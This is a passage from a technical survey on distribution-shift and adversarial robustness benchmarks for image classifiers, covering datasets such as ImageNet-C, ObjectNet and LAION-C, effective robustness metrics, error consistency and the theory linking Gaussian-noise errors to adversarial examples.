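The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so the benchmark's noise test also tests robustness to mild compression. Ford and colleagues measured the effect of this compression on an Inception v3 network they had trained on images with added Gaussian noise. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, the network was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, without JPEG compression, but only 10% accurate on the published files. A person can hardly see the difference between the two versions of the images.

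Averaged over all five severities of Gaussian noise, the accuracies were:

| Training | Noise added in memory | Published JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Training with noise appears to add 27.2 points of accuracy on the uncompressed version of ImageNet-C and 3.7 on the published JPEG version, so the network seems to have learned to handle uncompressed noise in particular. The published files aren't necessarily unrealistic, since many cameras also save pictures as JPEGs, but a paper that reports an ImageNet-C score should state which version it used.

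ImageNet-C's severity levels are also irregular. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much each corruption changes an image at each level. Their three measures compare pixel values, image structure and the features that a neural network extracts. By all three, elastic stretching changes an image more at severity 2 than at severity 5. A model's accuracy can therefore fall unevenly as severity increases, or even rise. Severity 3 of one corruption may also be much stronger than severity 3 of another.

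Becker and colleagues suggest describing each corruption by both its cause and its visual effect. Blur, for example, can come from a badly focused lens, a moving camera or software that smooths the picture. The results may look alike, but a model that handles one may fail on another. Becker and colleagues applied 59 kinds of degradation to 5,000 photographs and used them to test object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture. At the same nominal severity, ImageNet-C's corruptions generally did more damage than distortions from research on image quality. Simulated camera and system failures caused abrupt errors that the usual corruptions represent poorly.

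Simulated corruptions can still be informative about real ones. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that performance on ImageNet-C's artificial blur correlated with performance on real blur. But a formula can't easily imitate changes in how people take photographs or what they photograph, so researchers have to collect new images to test robustness to those changes.

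### New photographs and drawings

Four widely used datasets reuse ImageNet's classes, so researchers can test an ImageNet classifier on them without retraining it.

| Dataset | Images | Classes shared with ImageNet | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | The photographs, but as little as possible about how people chose them |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 113 | Background, camera angle and the object's rotation |
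| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Artworks, toys and other renditions replace photographs |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches replace photographs |

ImageNetV2 is an attempt to repeat ImageNet's data collection. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) took pictures from Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had, with similar upload dates, and gave paid online workers the original labeling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, although it should have stayed about the same. ResNet-152, for example, went from 78.3% to 67.0%.

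The newer models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, and the ranking of the models barely changed. If the drop had come from researchers tuning their models to the old test set over the years, the newer models should have lost the most, because they had benefited from the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. A later analysis, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, corrected for statistical biases in how Recht and colleagues had selected images and estimated a drop of only 3.6%, which would make ImageNetV2 a much milder shift than it first seemed.

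The shift in *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) is much larger and more deliberate. ImageNet mostly shows objects in typical positions and places, so a model can learn to rely on these cues. To remove them, the researchers paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. Instructions on each worker's phone specified a room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, all chosen at random. After checking the 95,824 photographs, the researchers kept 50,000. The performance of models trained on ImageNet dropped by 40–45% on the classes that the two datasets share.

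ObjectNet is easier in some ways, since its objects are mostly centered and rarely hidden. It also excludes beds, plants and people, because every object had to be something a person could safely pick up and turn around indoors. Because each photograph comes with its assigned room, angle and rotation, testers can estimate the effect of each factor separately.

ImageNet-R contains the kinds of pictures that ImageNet's creators had told their workers to leave out. Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for terms such as "cartoon", "origami" and "tattoo", then had people check the results. A ResNet-50 got 63.9% of these pictures wrong, compared with 7.9% of ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes, an increase of 56 points. Its error on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include many similar dog breeds, is 23.9%, so using that as the baseline would make the increase look like only 40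 points.

Wang, Ge and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name and removing the wrong results by hand. Sketches have no color and little texture, so a model has to rely mainly on shape. AlexNet classified 12% of the sketches correctly, while Recht and colleagues measured its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test photographs at 56.5%. ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so similar results on both are weaker evidence than similar results on two separate collections would be.

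Most of these datasets change many things at once, so a drop in accuracy has several possible causes. Hendrycks and colleagues used StreetView StoreFronts, a dataset of shopfront pictures, to separate them. Its training images all come from North America in 2019 and from one camera system, and each test set changes just one factor, either the year, the country or the camera. Testing on pictures from France roughly doubled the error rate, while changing the year or camera had much less effect.

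### Clean accuracy and effective robustness

A model that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on shifted ones too, so high accuracy on shifted images doesn't necessarily indicate unusual robustness. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the ordinary test set to 75% on the shifted one, while a second model's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted images, even though its accuracy fell by 14 points and the first model's by only 5. Accuracy on ordinary images is therefore a confounder when accuracy on shifted images is used to measure robustness.

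Taori and colleagues therefore compare a model with what one would expect from its clean accuracy. Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline β(x) is the shifted accuracy that is typical of standard models with clean accuracy x. Effective robustness is the difference:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 gives a simple baseline. In percentages, it is β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2. If the shifted test set in the example were ImageNetV2, the two models would score as follows:

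| | acc₁ | acc₂ | β(acc₁) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 75% | 68.6% | +6.4 points |
| Second model | 90% | 76% | 79.7% | −3.7 points |

The first model does better than its clean accuracy predicts, and the second does worse. The second row is only an illustration, because the best model Recht and colleagues tested had a clean accuracy of 82.9% and the line may not hold at 90%.

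Comparing the drops in accuracy can mislead, although it would give the same ranking here. On this baseline, a standard model at 60% falls to 46.4%, a loss of 13.6 points, while a standard model at 80% loses 11.4 points. The smaller drop makes the second model look more robust, but both have an effective robustness of zero.

Recht and colleagues' straight line also predicts a negative accuracy for any model with clean accuracy below about 18%. Taori and colleagues avoid this by converting each accuracy x, written as a fraction, to log(x/(1 − x)) before fitting the line, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%. They fitted the line to 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness technique. Clean accuracy explained almost all the variation among these models on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet, but only 83% on one set of video frames. A small ρ is therefore weaker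 evidence of added robustness on those frames than on the other two datasets.

High effective robustness doesn't make a model useful. Suppose a standard model scores 76% on ordinary images and 64.2% on shifted ones, exactly on the ImageNetV2 line. A robustness technique changes these to 60% and 50%. The baseline for 60% is 46.4%, so the altered model has an effective robustness of +3.6 points. But it is worse than the original on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, which compares the altered model f′ with the original f on the shifted data:

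τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

In this example, τ is 50 − 64.2 = −14.2 points. (Relative robustness is unrelated to Relative mCE, despite the similar name.) Taori and colleagues argue that a useful technique should make both ρ and τ positive.

### Corruptions that models have already seen

ImageNet-C was designed for models trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many newer models are trained on hundreds of millions of web images, including plenty of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. A high score may then reflect training on similar images rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones. The same applies to drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues discounted the good ImageNet-R results of a model trained on a billion Instagram pictures because Instagram contains renditions and ImageNet excludes them. Effective robustness doesn't solve the problem if the baseline comes from models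 trained on ImageNet alone, because a model that has seen many cartoons can beat that baseline on cartoons.

Data augmentation, or altering the training images, can create the same problem on a smaller scale. Mintun and colleagues found in 2021 that some augmentations improved ImageNet-C scores because they resembled the benchmark's corruptions. A follow-up dataset, ImageNet-C̄, adds ten corruptions chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C.

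Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed the six artificial distortions in *LAION-C* to be new even to models trained on web data such as LAION, a family of large public datasets of images and captions. Each distortion has five intensities, and the test uses only 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, so that people can take it too.

A low score doesn't indicate a lack of robustness if the distorted images are impossible to classify. To check whether this was the case, Li and colleagues took a large Transformer trained on LAION images and trained it further on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions.

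| Distortion | What it does to the image | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from small pictures of similar color | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as bent vertical strokes | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts segments and color channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of grid cells in a checkerboard pattern | 88.2% | 97.8% |
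| Geometric shapes | Covers it with squares, circles and stars | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over it | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The large gains show that the distorted images still contain enough information to identify most of the objects. They also illustrate the original worry, because training on a corruption can greatly raise the score.

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. They easily found LAION pictures that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from LAION-C on a standard measure of the distance between image collections, computed from a neural network's features. The models' scores had plateaued on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but were lower and much more spread out on LAION-C.

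LAION-C's difficulty alone doesn't show that its corruptions are unfamiliar to models. It was bound to be hard, because Li and colleagues set the intensities so that either people or a standard Transformer would do no better than chance at the highest level. The greater spread of scores is still useful, because a benchmark on which most good models score about the same can't show which of them is more robust.

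LAION-C also tested 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best models matched or beat the best human participants on most of the distortions, though people did better when the vertical-line distortion was strongest. This suggests that web-trained models have not improved only because they had already seen the test corruptions. But cameras rarely produce mosaics or fields of stickers, so a LAION-C score is a better measure of how a model handles unfamiliar distortions than of how it will perform in fog.

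Any public benchmark can also end up in later training data. Barbu and colleagues therefore put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image, so that anyone who suspects a leak can search a training set for bordered images. Testers remove the border before using the images. Becker and colleagues' taxonomy doesn't help with this problem because it sorts corruptions by cause and appearance, not by how common they are in training data.

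Another approach is to accept that the training data is unknown and test the conditions a model will face in use. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) give a language model a description of the setting and have it pick suitable corruptions from a fixed list, such as clouds for satellite pictures. Their test also works without correct labels, because it can count how often a corruption changes the tested model's answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich had used the same idea in ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C made of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. The drawback is that this count measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that labels every picture "car" would get a perfect score.

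## What two separate scores can and cannot show

Robust accuracy and scores on natural changes come from different tests, which researchers often run on different models. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, ARES-Bench, partly in response to this practice. They thought that because most earlier benchmarks concentrated on attacks and rarely tested natural changes, "they cannot disclose the relationship between different aspects of model robustness". Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, likewise observe that work on attacks and work on shifted data have mostly been separate, and give RobustBench's separate leaderboards as an example.

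Liu and colleagues cite one exception, RobustART, a 2021 benchmark that tested dozens of network designs under both attacks and natural shifts. Their main objection is that it leaves out the best available models because it trained its models with matched settings.

Adversarial and natural robustness can be related in at least four senses, and each needs a different kind of study. Whether separate scores are enough depends on the sense.

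| Question | What a study has to do |
|---|---|
| Do models that score high on one test score high on the other? | Give the same models both tests |
| Does training for one kind of robustness change the other? | Train the same network with and without the method, then give both versions both tests |
| Do attacks and natural changes cause errors on the same images? | Record the result for each image under both tests |
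| Does a natural change make an attack easier? | Attack images that have already changed |

Average scores from separate tests are enough to answer the questions about models and about training, but the other two questions require data that those averages don't contain.

### Do models that score high on one test score high on the other?

Measuring the correlation between adversarial and natural robustness requires both scores for each model. If one leaderboard ranks models A, B and C under attack and another ranks D, E and F on corrupted images, the two sets of scores cannot be correlated. RobustBench had this problem in 2021, when its CIFAR-10 leaderboards listed 63 models under ℓ∞ attack but only 15 for corruptions.

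Anyone can fix this problem, though, by downloading many of RobustBench's models and running the missing test. Croce and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced the benchmark, testing attack-trained models on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on two other collections of similar pictures. Accuracy on these images tended to rise with robust accuracy. This counts against the complaint, since two separate tests did reveal a relation. But Croce and colleagues note that clean accuracy often rose too, so the models may have done better on the shifted images just because they were better classifiers.

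### How the choice of models changes the answer

Even when every model is scored on both tests, the correlation between the scores depends heavily on which models are included. One example is a table in the 2023 version of OODRobustBench, which gives scores for 20 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and two models trained to withstand corruptions (Diffenderfer et al., 2021; Kireev et al., 2022). The table's shifted accuracy is the mean of two averages, one over four collections of new or restyled pictures and the other over 15 corruptions at five severities. Robust accuracy is measured on the ordinary test images.

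| Model | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, most robust of 20 | 93.25% | 76.04% | 70.76% |
| Adversarially trained, 2nd | 95.23% | 79.09% | 69.50% |
| Adversarially trained, 10th | 93.69% | 77.22% | 64.74% |
| Adversarially trained, 15th | 87.50% | 70.23% | 56.75% |
| Adversarially trained, 20th | 83.34% | 64.96% | 43.33% |
| Diffenderfer and colleagues, corruption-trained | 96.56% | 83.54% | 1.00% |
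| Kireev and colleagues, corruption-trained | 94.75% | 80.39% | 0.16% |

The Pearson correlation ranges from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line. Across the 20 adversarially trained models, the correlation between shifted accuracy and robust accuracy is +0.88. Adding the two corruption-trained models changes it to −0.35. Adding only the model from Diffenderfer and colleagues is enough to make it negative, at −0.16.

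The choice of statistic also matters. Pearson correlation is sensitive to extreme values, and the two models with almost no robust accuracy are extreme. Rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is also +0.88 without those two models but falls to +0.41 when they are included. Across all 22 models, the relation is therefore negative by Pearson correlation and positive by rank correlation.

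I wouldn't call any of these figures the true correlation, and there probably isn't one.

Each figure describes a particular pool of models. Among adversarially trained models, the more robust ones are likely to do better on shifted images as well. But corruption training may not also stop attacks, since in the last two rows the models with the highest shifted accuracy have almost no robust accuracy.

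Clean accuracy explains most of the +0.88 correlation between shifted and robust accuracy. Among the 20 adversarially trained models, shifted and clean accuracy have a correlation of +0.995, so the shifted score adds little information about these models. With clean accuracy held constant, the correlation between shifted and robust accuracy is about −0.4, which could easily be chance with only 20 models. Taori and colleagues designed effective robustness to remove this confounding.

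Even in a large study, the correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness can depend on which models are included. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet models and found no significant correlation between the two. When they kept only models similar to those in ARES-Bench, the correlation was +0.65.

The choice of which models to compare can also hide a relation between two scores. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and Lin (2022) found that ordinary and shifted accuracy sometimes move in opposite directions, and that researchers who keep only the models with the best ordinary accuracy will miss this. They did not study attacks, but a leaderboard that mostly attracts models with high robust accuracy could similarly hide a relation between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural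 changes.

The attack budget also affects the result. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares robust accuracy at three budgets with scores on many other benchmarks, and some of the correlations change substantially as the budget grows. Any report of a correlation between adversarial and natural robustness should therefore include both the attack budget and the pool of models.

### Does training for one kind of robustness change the other?

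A correlation across leaderboard models can't isolate the effect of the training method, because the models differ in other ways too. Some are larger, and some are trained on extra data, which Croce and colleagues say gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. To measure the effect of the training method, researchers have to compare two versions of the same network that differ only in that method.

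ARES-Bench contains both kinds of comparison, and they give opposite results. The table shows three of its networks. The natural score is an average over ten datasets, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Network | Natural score, ordinary training | Natural score, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.1% | 30.2% | 34.1% |
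| Swin-B | 46.7% | 42.0% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 51.0% | 44.4% | 60.1% |

Among the adversarially trained networks, those with higher robust accuracy also have higher natural scores. Across all 19 such models in ARES-Bench, the correlation is +0.97. But adversarial training lowered the natural score of each network in the table. The correlation is positive because better network designs do well on both tests, while adversarial training usually raises adversarial robustness and reduces natural robustness.

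This probably explains a disagreement about the ARES-Bench results. Hesse and colleagues cite them as evidence that the two kinds of robustness are positively correlated, whereas Liu and colleagues themselves report a trade-off. Both descriptions fit the data, because the correlation appears across different models and the trade-off appears across different ways of training the same model.

The trade-off has exceptions. For example, adversarial training raised the natural score of ViT-B, a Transformer, from 35.8% to 39.1%. The trade-off also partly reflects a loss of clean accuracy. Three of the ten datasets averaged into the natural score are the ordinary ImageNet test set, a relabeled version of it, and ImageNetV2, so lower clean accuracy reduces the score even if accuracy on the other seven datasets stays the same.

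Averages can also hide opposite effects on different corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved robustness to many corruptions but made the model much worse on fog and contrast. At the highest severity of contrast change, the adversarially trained model's accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary model. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also reports large losses on fog and contrast after ℓ∞ adversarial training. Researchers can find such effects with separate tests if they publish a score for each corruption.

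### Do attacks and natural changes cause errors on the same images?

Suppose a model classifies 60% of a set of images correctly under attack and 60% correctly in fog. These scores don't determine how many images it gets right in both tests. In general, if the two accuracies are a and b, the share correct in both must lie between these limits:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share correct in both ≤ min(a, b)

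With a = b = 0.6, the share can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The table shows both extremes and the share if the two kinds of error were independent.

| | Correct in both | Correct only under attack | Correct only in fog | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors overlap as much as possible | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Errors are independent | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| Errors overlap as little as possible | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

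In the top row, the same difficult images cause all the errors on both tests, so a developer could concentrate on those images. In the bottom row, no image fails both tests, and the errors may have different causes. A leaderboard would show 60% for both tests in every case.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a way to measure this overlap, which they call error consistency. They used it to compare two classifiers, or a classifier and a person, on exactly the same images, but the arithmetic also works for one classifier under two tests. It starts with the agreement expected by chance:

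expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For two accuracies of 60%, this is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The observed agreement is the share of images that are correct in both tests or wrong in both. Error consistency is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The three rows of the table have observed agreements of 1, 0.52 and 0.2, which give κ values of 1, 0 and about −0.67. Telling the rows apart requires results for individual images.

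Knowing the clean accuracy narrows the range of possible overlap. Suppose clean accuracy is 80%. An image that the model gets wrong without any change also counts as an error under attack, and most such images will probably stay wrong in fog. If all of them do, the images it gets right under attack and those it gets right in fog all come from the same 80%, so the share correct in both is at least 60 + 60 − 80 = 40%. But some of this overlap comes only from the clean errors. To learn whether attacks and fog expose the same weaknesses, a researcher should leave out the clean errors and calculate κ on the remaining images.

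If an attack succeeds on every image, the overlap between errors under attack and errors after corruption is uninformative. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 0.00%, so every image it gets wrong after a corruption is also one it gets wrong under attack. But the attack succeeds on all the other images too, so κ is 0. A smaller attack budget would help, as would comparing the size of the smallest successful attack between images the network still classifies correctly after the corruption and images it doesn't.

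Smaller differences in accuracy also limit κ, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out. If a model is 70% accurate in fog and 40% accurate under attack, κ can't exceed about 0.44, even if every image the model gets right under attack is one it also gets right in fog. A low κ may therefore result from unequal scores rather than unrelated errors.

ARES-Bench tests both kinds of robustness, but readers can't answer this question from its published averages. Liu and colleagues ran their white-box attacks on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet test images, while their natural tests used other collections, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Photographs in a new collection have no counterparts in the original test set, so researchers can match the errors image by image only if they also attack the new photographs. Corruptions are easier to study this way because each corrupted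 image has a clean original that researchers can attack.

### Does a natural change make an attack easier?

Separate scores for natural changes and attacks don't determine a model's accuracy when both occur together. For example, a model might have 90% accuracy on clear images, 70% on foggy images and 50% on clear images under attack. These scores are consistent with any accuracy from 0 to 70% on foggy images under attack.

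Suppose that the result is 35%. Whether fog made the attack easier depends on the comparison:

| | Correct before the attack | Correct after the attack | Points lost | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 90% | 50% | 40 | 56% |
| Foggy images | 70% | 35% | 35 | 50% |

In fog, the attack lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points but overturns a larger share of the model's correct answers. The share is the better measure of how easy the attack is, because an attacker gains nothing by attacking an image that the model already gets wrong. Li and colleagues attack images after corruptions and other shifts, so their benchmark can be used to test whether attacks are easier on such images, whereas the white-box tests in ARES-Bench start from ordinary photographs.

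## Theory linking errors in random noise to adversarial examples

A formula for converting between natural and adversarial robustness scores would make separate tests of each more informative. Ford and colleagues use one that relates errors in Gaussian noise, a natural change, to adversarial changes measured by their ℓ2 norm. It uses the share of noisy copies of an image that a model gets wrong to calculate the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. The formula is exact for linear models, and they tested how well it describes neural networks.

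### The formula for a linear model

A linear model with two classes divides the space of images in two with a flat decision boundary. If a clean image lies on the correct side, at distance d from the boundary, the model misclassifies every noisy copy that falls on the other side.

Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, because sideways movement leaves the distance unchanged. Call this part z. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so z also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The model makes an error when z is larger than d, so its error rate μ on noisy copies is

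μ = P[z > d] = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear model that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, with brightness from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is about 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the image. RobustBench's ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so an attacker would need less than half of it to fool the model on this image.

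### Why dimension matters

The number of pixel values, n, doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines how far the noise moves the image. The squared length of the noise is a sum of n squared numbers that average σ² each, so a typical noisy copy lies about σ√n from the clean image. For the same 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, the distances are:

| Input | n | Distance to a typical noisy copy | Distance to the nearest error |
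|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.23 |
| 224-by-224 color image | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 |

On a CIFAR-10 image, this model withstands 99% of random changes with a length of about 5.54, but a change chosen to fool it can succeed at less than a twentieth of that length. Any flat decision boundary produces this gap, because random noise moves the image almost entirely parallel to the boundary, while an attacker moves it straight toward the boundary.

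Earlier researchers had worked out much of this geometry. Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, showed that for linear classifiers, the random noise needed to cause an error is larger than the adversarial change by a factor proportional to √n. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to boundaries with small curvature. They also showed that an attacker who can only combine m randomly chosen directions needs a change about √(n/m) times as long as the smallest unrestricted one, so an attacker limited to 1% of the directions needs a change only ten times as long. When they tested this case on VGG-19, an ImageNet network, the ratio averaged 1.04 times the prediction. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived similar results for other kinds of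 random noise.

Fawzi and colleagues considered this a "blessing of dimensionality", because a model can withstand random noise even on images very close to its decision boundary. Ford and colleagues used the same relation in reverse to argue that if a model makes even a few errors in noise, its boundary is probably very close to the clean image.

### How closely neural networks follow the formula

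The boundary of a neural network isn't flat, so the formula might fail. To check, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image, then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Most results were close to the linear prediction.

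The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, with errors farther away than predicted. On average, noise training and adversarial training both increased the noise level that a network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on the tolerable noise level, while adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance. The two quantities are therefore linked, but training can change their ratio.

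The agreement is also looser for individual images. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a PGD attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network labeled the image "indri", a kind of lemur. The noise result for one wrong class may therefore be of little use for estimating the distance to errors in other classes.

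### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that doesn't require a flat boundary. Take a clean image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and let μ be the probability that the result falls in the error set E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies that, if μ is below one half,

median distance from a noisy copy to E ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

This holds for an error set E of any shape, and so for any model. The two sides are equal when E is a half-space, as it is for a linear model. Linear models therefore keep the noisy copies as far from errors as is possible at a given error rate in noise. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.23 of an error. A more general form of the theorem shows that at least 99.6% of them must lie within 0.5.

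The theorem bounds the distance to the nearest error from noisy images, but not from clean ones. For example, a model could classify every point within distance 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image correctly and every point beyond that distance incorrectly. With noise at σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would be misclassified. A typical noisy copy would be only about 0.16 from an error, which agrees with the theorem, but an attacker starting from the clean image would need a much larger change, of 5.71.

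The theorem does not rule out such a model. The claim that errors in noise imply adversarial examples near clean images therefore depends on the experiments, which found that real boundaries behave as if nearly flat. The paper's title calls adversarial examples "a natural consequence" of errors in noise, a claim that is proved for noisy images and well supported, but not proved, for clean ones.

For noisy images, the five networks in the study were close to the theoretical limit on robustness. A network near that limit can't become much more robust around noisy images unless it also makes fewer errors in noise. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helped on CIFAR-10 mainly because it reduced those errors.

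### Errors too rare for a noise test to find

The formula also implies that adversarial robustness requires a very low error rate in noise. For a linear model to have no error within 0.5 of an image, its error rate at σ = 0.1 must be below Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. A test with one noisy copy of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images couldn't distinguish this from an error rate of one in a million, at which the nearest error would be less than 0.5 away.

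Training on noisy images doesn't come close to achieving such rates. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15, and its accuracy in the same noise was 99.9% on training images but only 77.5% on test images. When σ was 0.1 in both training and testing, about 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. By the linear formula, each of those images has an error within a distance of about 0.31.

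This helps to explain why the corruption-trained models on RobustBench have high accuracy on corrupted images but almost none under attack. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes to a CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74. A model that misclassifies a few percent of noisy images should have errors well within that distance. The ordinary corruption score is too coarse to show the differences in error rate that matter under attack.

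Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, make the case against using noise to look for adversarial examples. Suppose that a flat boundary lies at distance ε from an image, and a tester draws random changes uniformly from a ball of radius δ. They prove that the chance of any one draw crossing the boundary is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

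For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as wide as the distance to the boundary, this is about one in ten million.

Their experiments used networks that each distinguish between two CIFAR-10 classes. An attack fooled the median network on 90% of test images. For each vulnerable image, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations, none longer than a given multiple of the perturbation that had fooled the network.

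| Maximum length of the random changes | Vulnerable images on which at least one change caused an error |
|---|---|
| 2 times the attack | 0.17% |
| 5 times the attack | 2.57% |
| 10 times the attack | 40.57% |

The last two figures are small or moderate, but far higher than a flat boundary would produce. With a flat boundary, 2,000 random draws at ten times the attack's length should find errors for at most about 0.02% of the images. The boundaries may be curved, or the simple gradient attack may have missed closer errors. The attack would only need to have overestimated the distance to the nearest error by a factor of about 1.6 to explain the figures.

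Sutton and colleagues' results are broadly compatible with Ford and colleagues', because a measurable error rate in noise is evidence that an attack will succeed, but the lack of observed errors is only weak evidence that it will fail. They disagree more about training with noise. Sutton and colleagues found that even large amounts of noise did little to reduce vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy, whereas Ford and colleagues found a moderate gain in robustness. They used different networks and measures, so the effect of noise training probably depends on the setup.

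### Noise as a check on defenses

Ford and colleagues also tested defenses that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, removing noise with a second network, and randomly resizing the image. All of them had relied on gradient masking. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, whereas ordinary training on noisy images did. The defenses' inventors could therefore have noticed the problem without designing a stronger attack. Ford and colleagues recommend error in noise as a practical measure for anyone proposing a defense.

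The check can fail in the other direction. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a model to classify MNIST, a dataset of small gray images of handwritten digits. The model withstands small ℓ∞ changes but handles most kinds of noise worse than an ordinary model does.

| Test | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
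| Pepper noise | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random small distortions of shape | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The model seems to apply a threshold to each pixel, which works because MNIST pixels are mostly black or white. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, an attacker whose ℓ∞ budget is below 0.5 can't turn a black pixel white. But Gaussian noise has no such limit, and at σ = 0.3 it pushes about 5% of black pixels over the threshold, which could be more than 30 pixels in a 784-pixel image. The threshold makes the model far from linear, so the formula doesn't apply.

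A defense that doesn't improve accuracy in noise is therefore suspect and should be tested against more attacks, but accuracy in noise can't prove that a defense works or that it is useless.

### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing avoids these uncertainties by building a new classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If f gives the most common class with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 norm below

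R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, for example, R is about 0.58.

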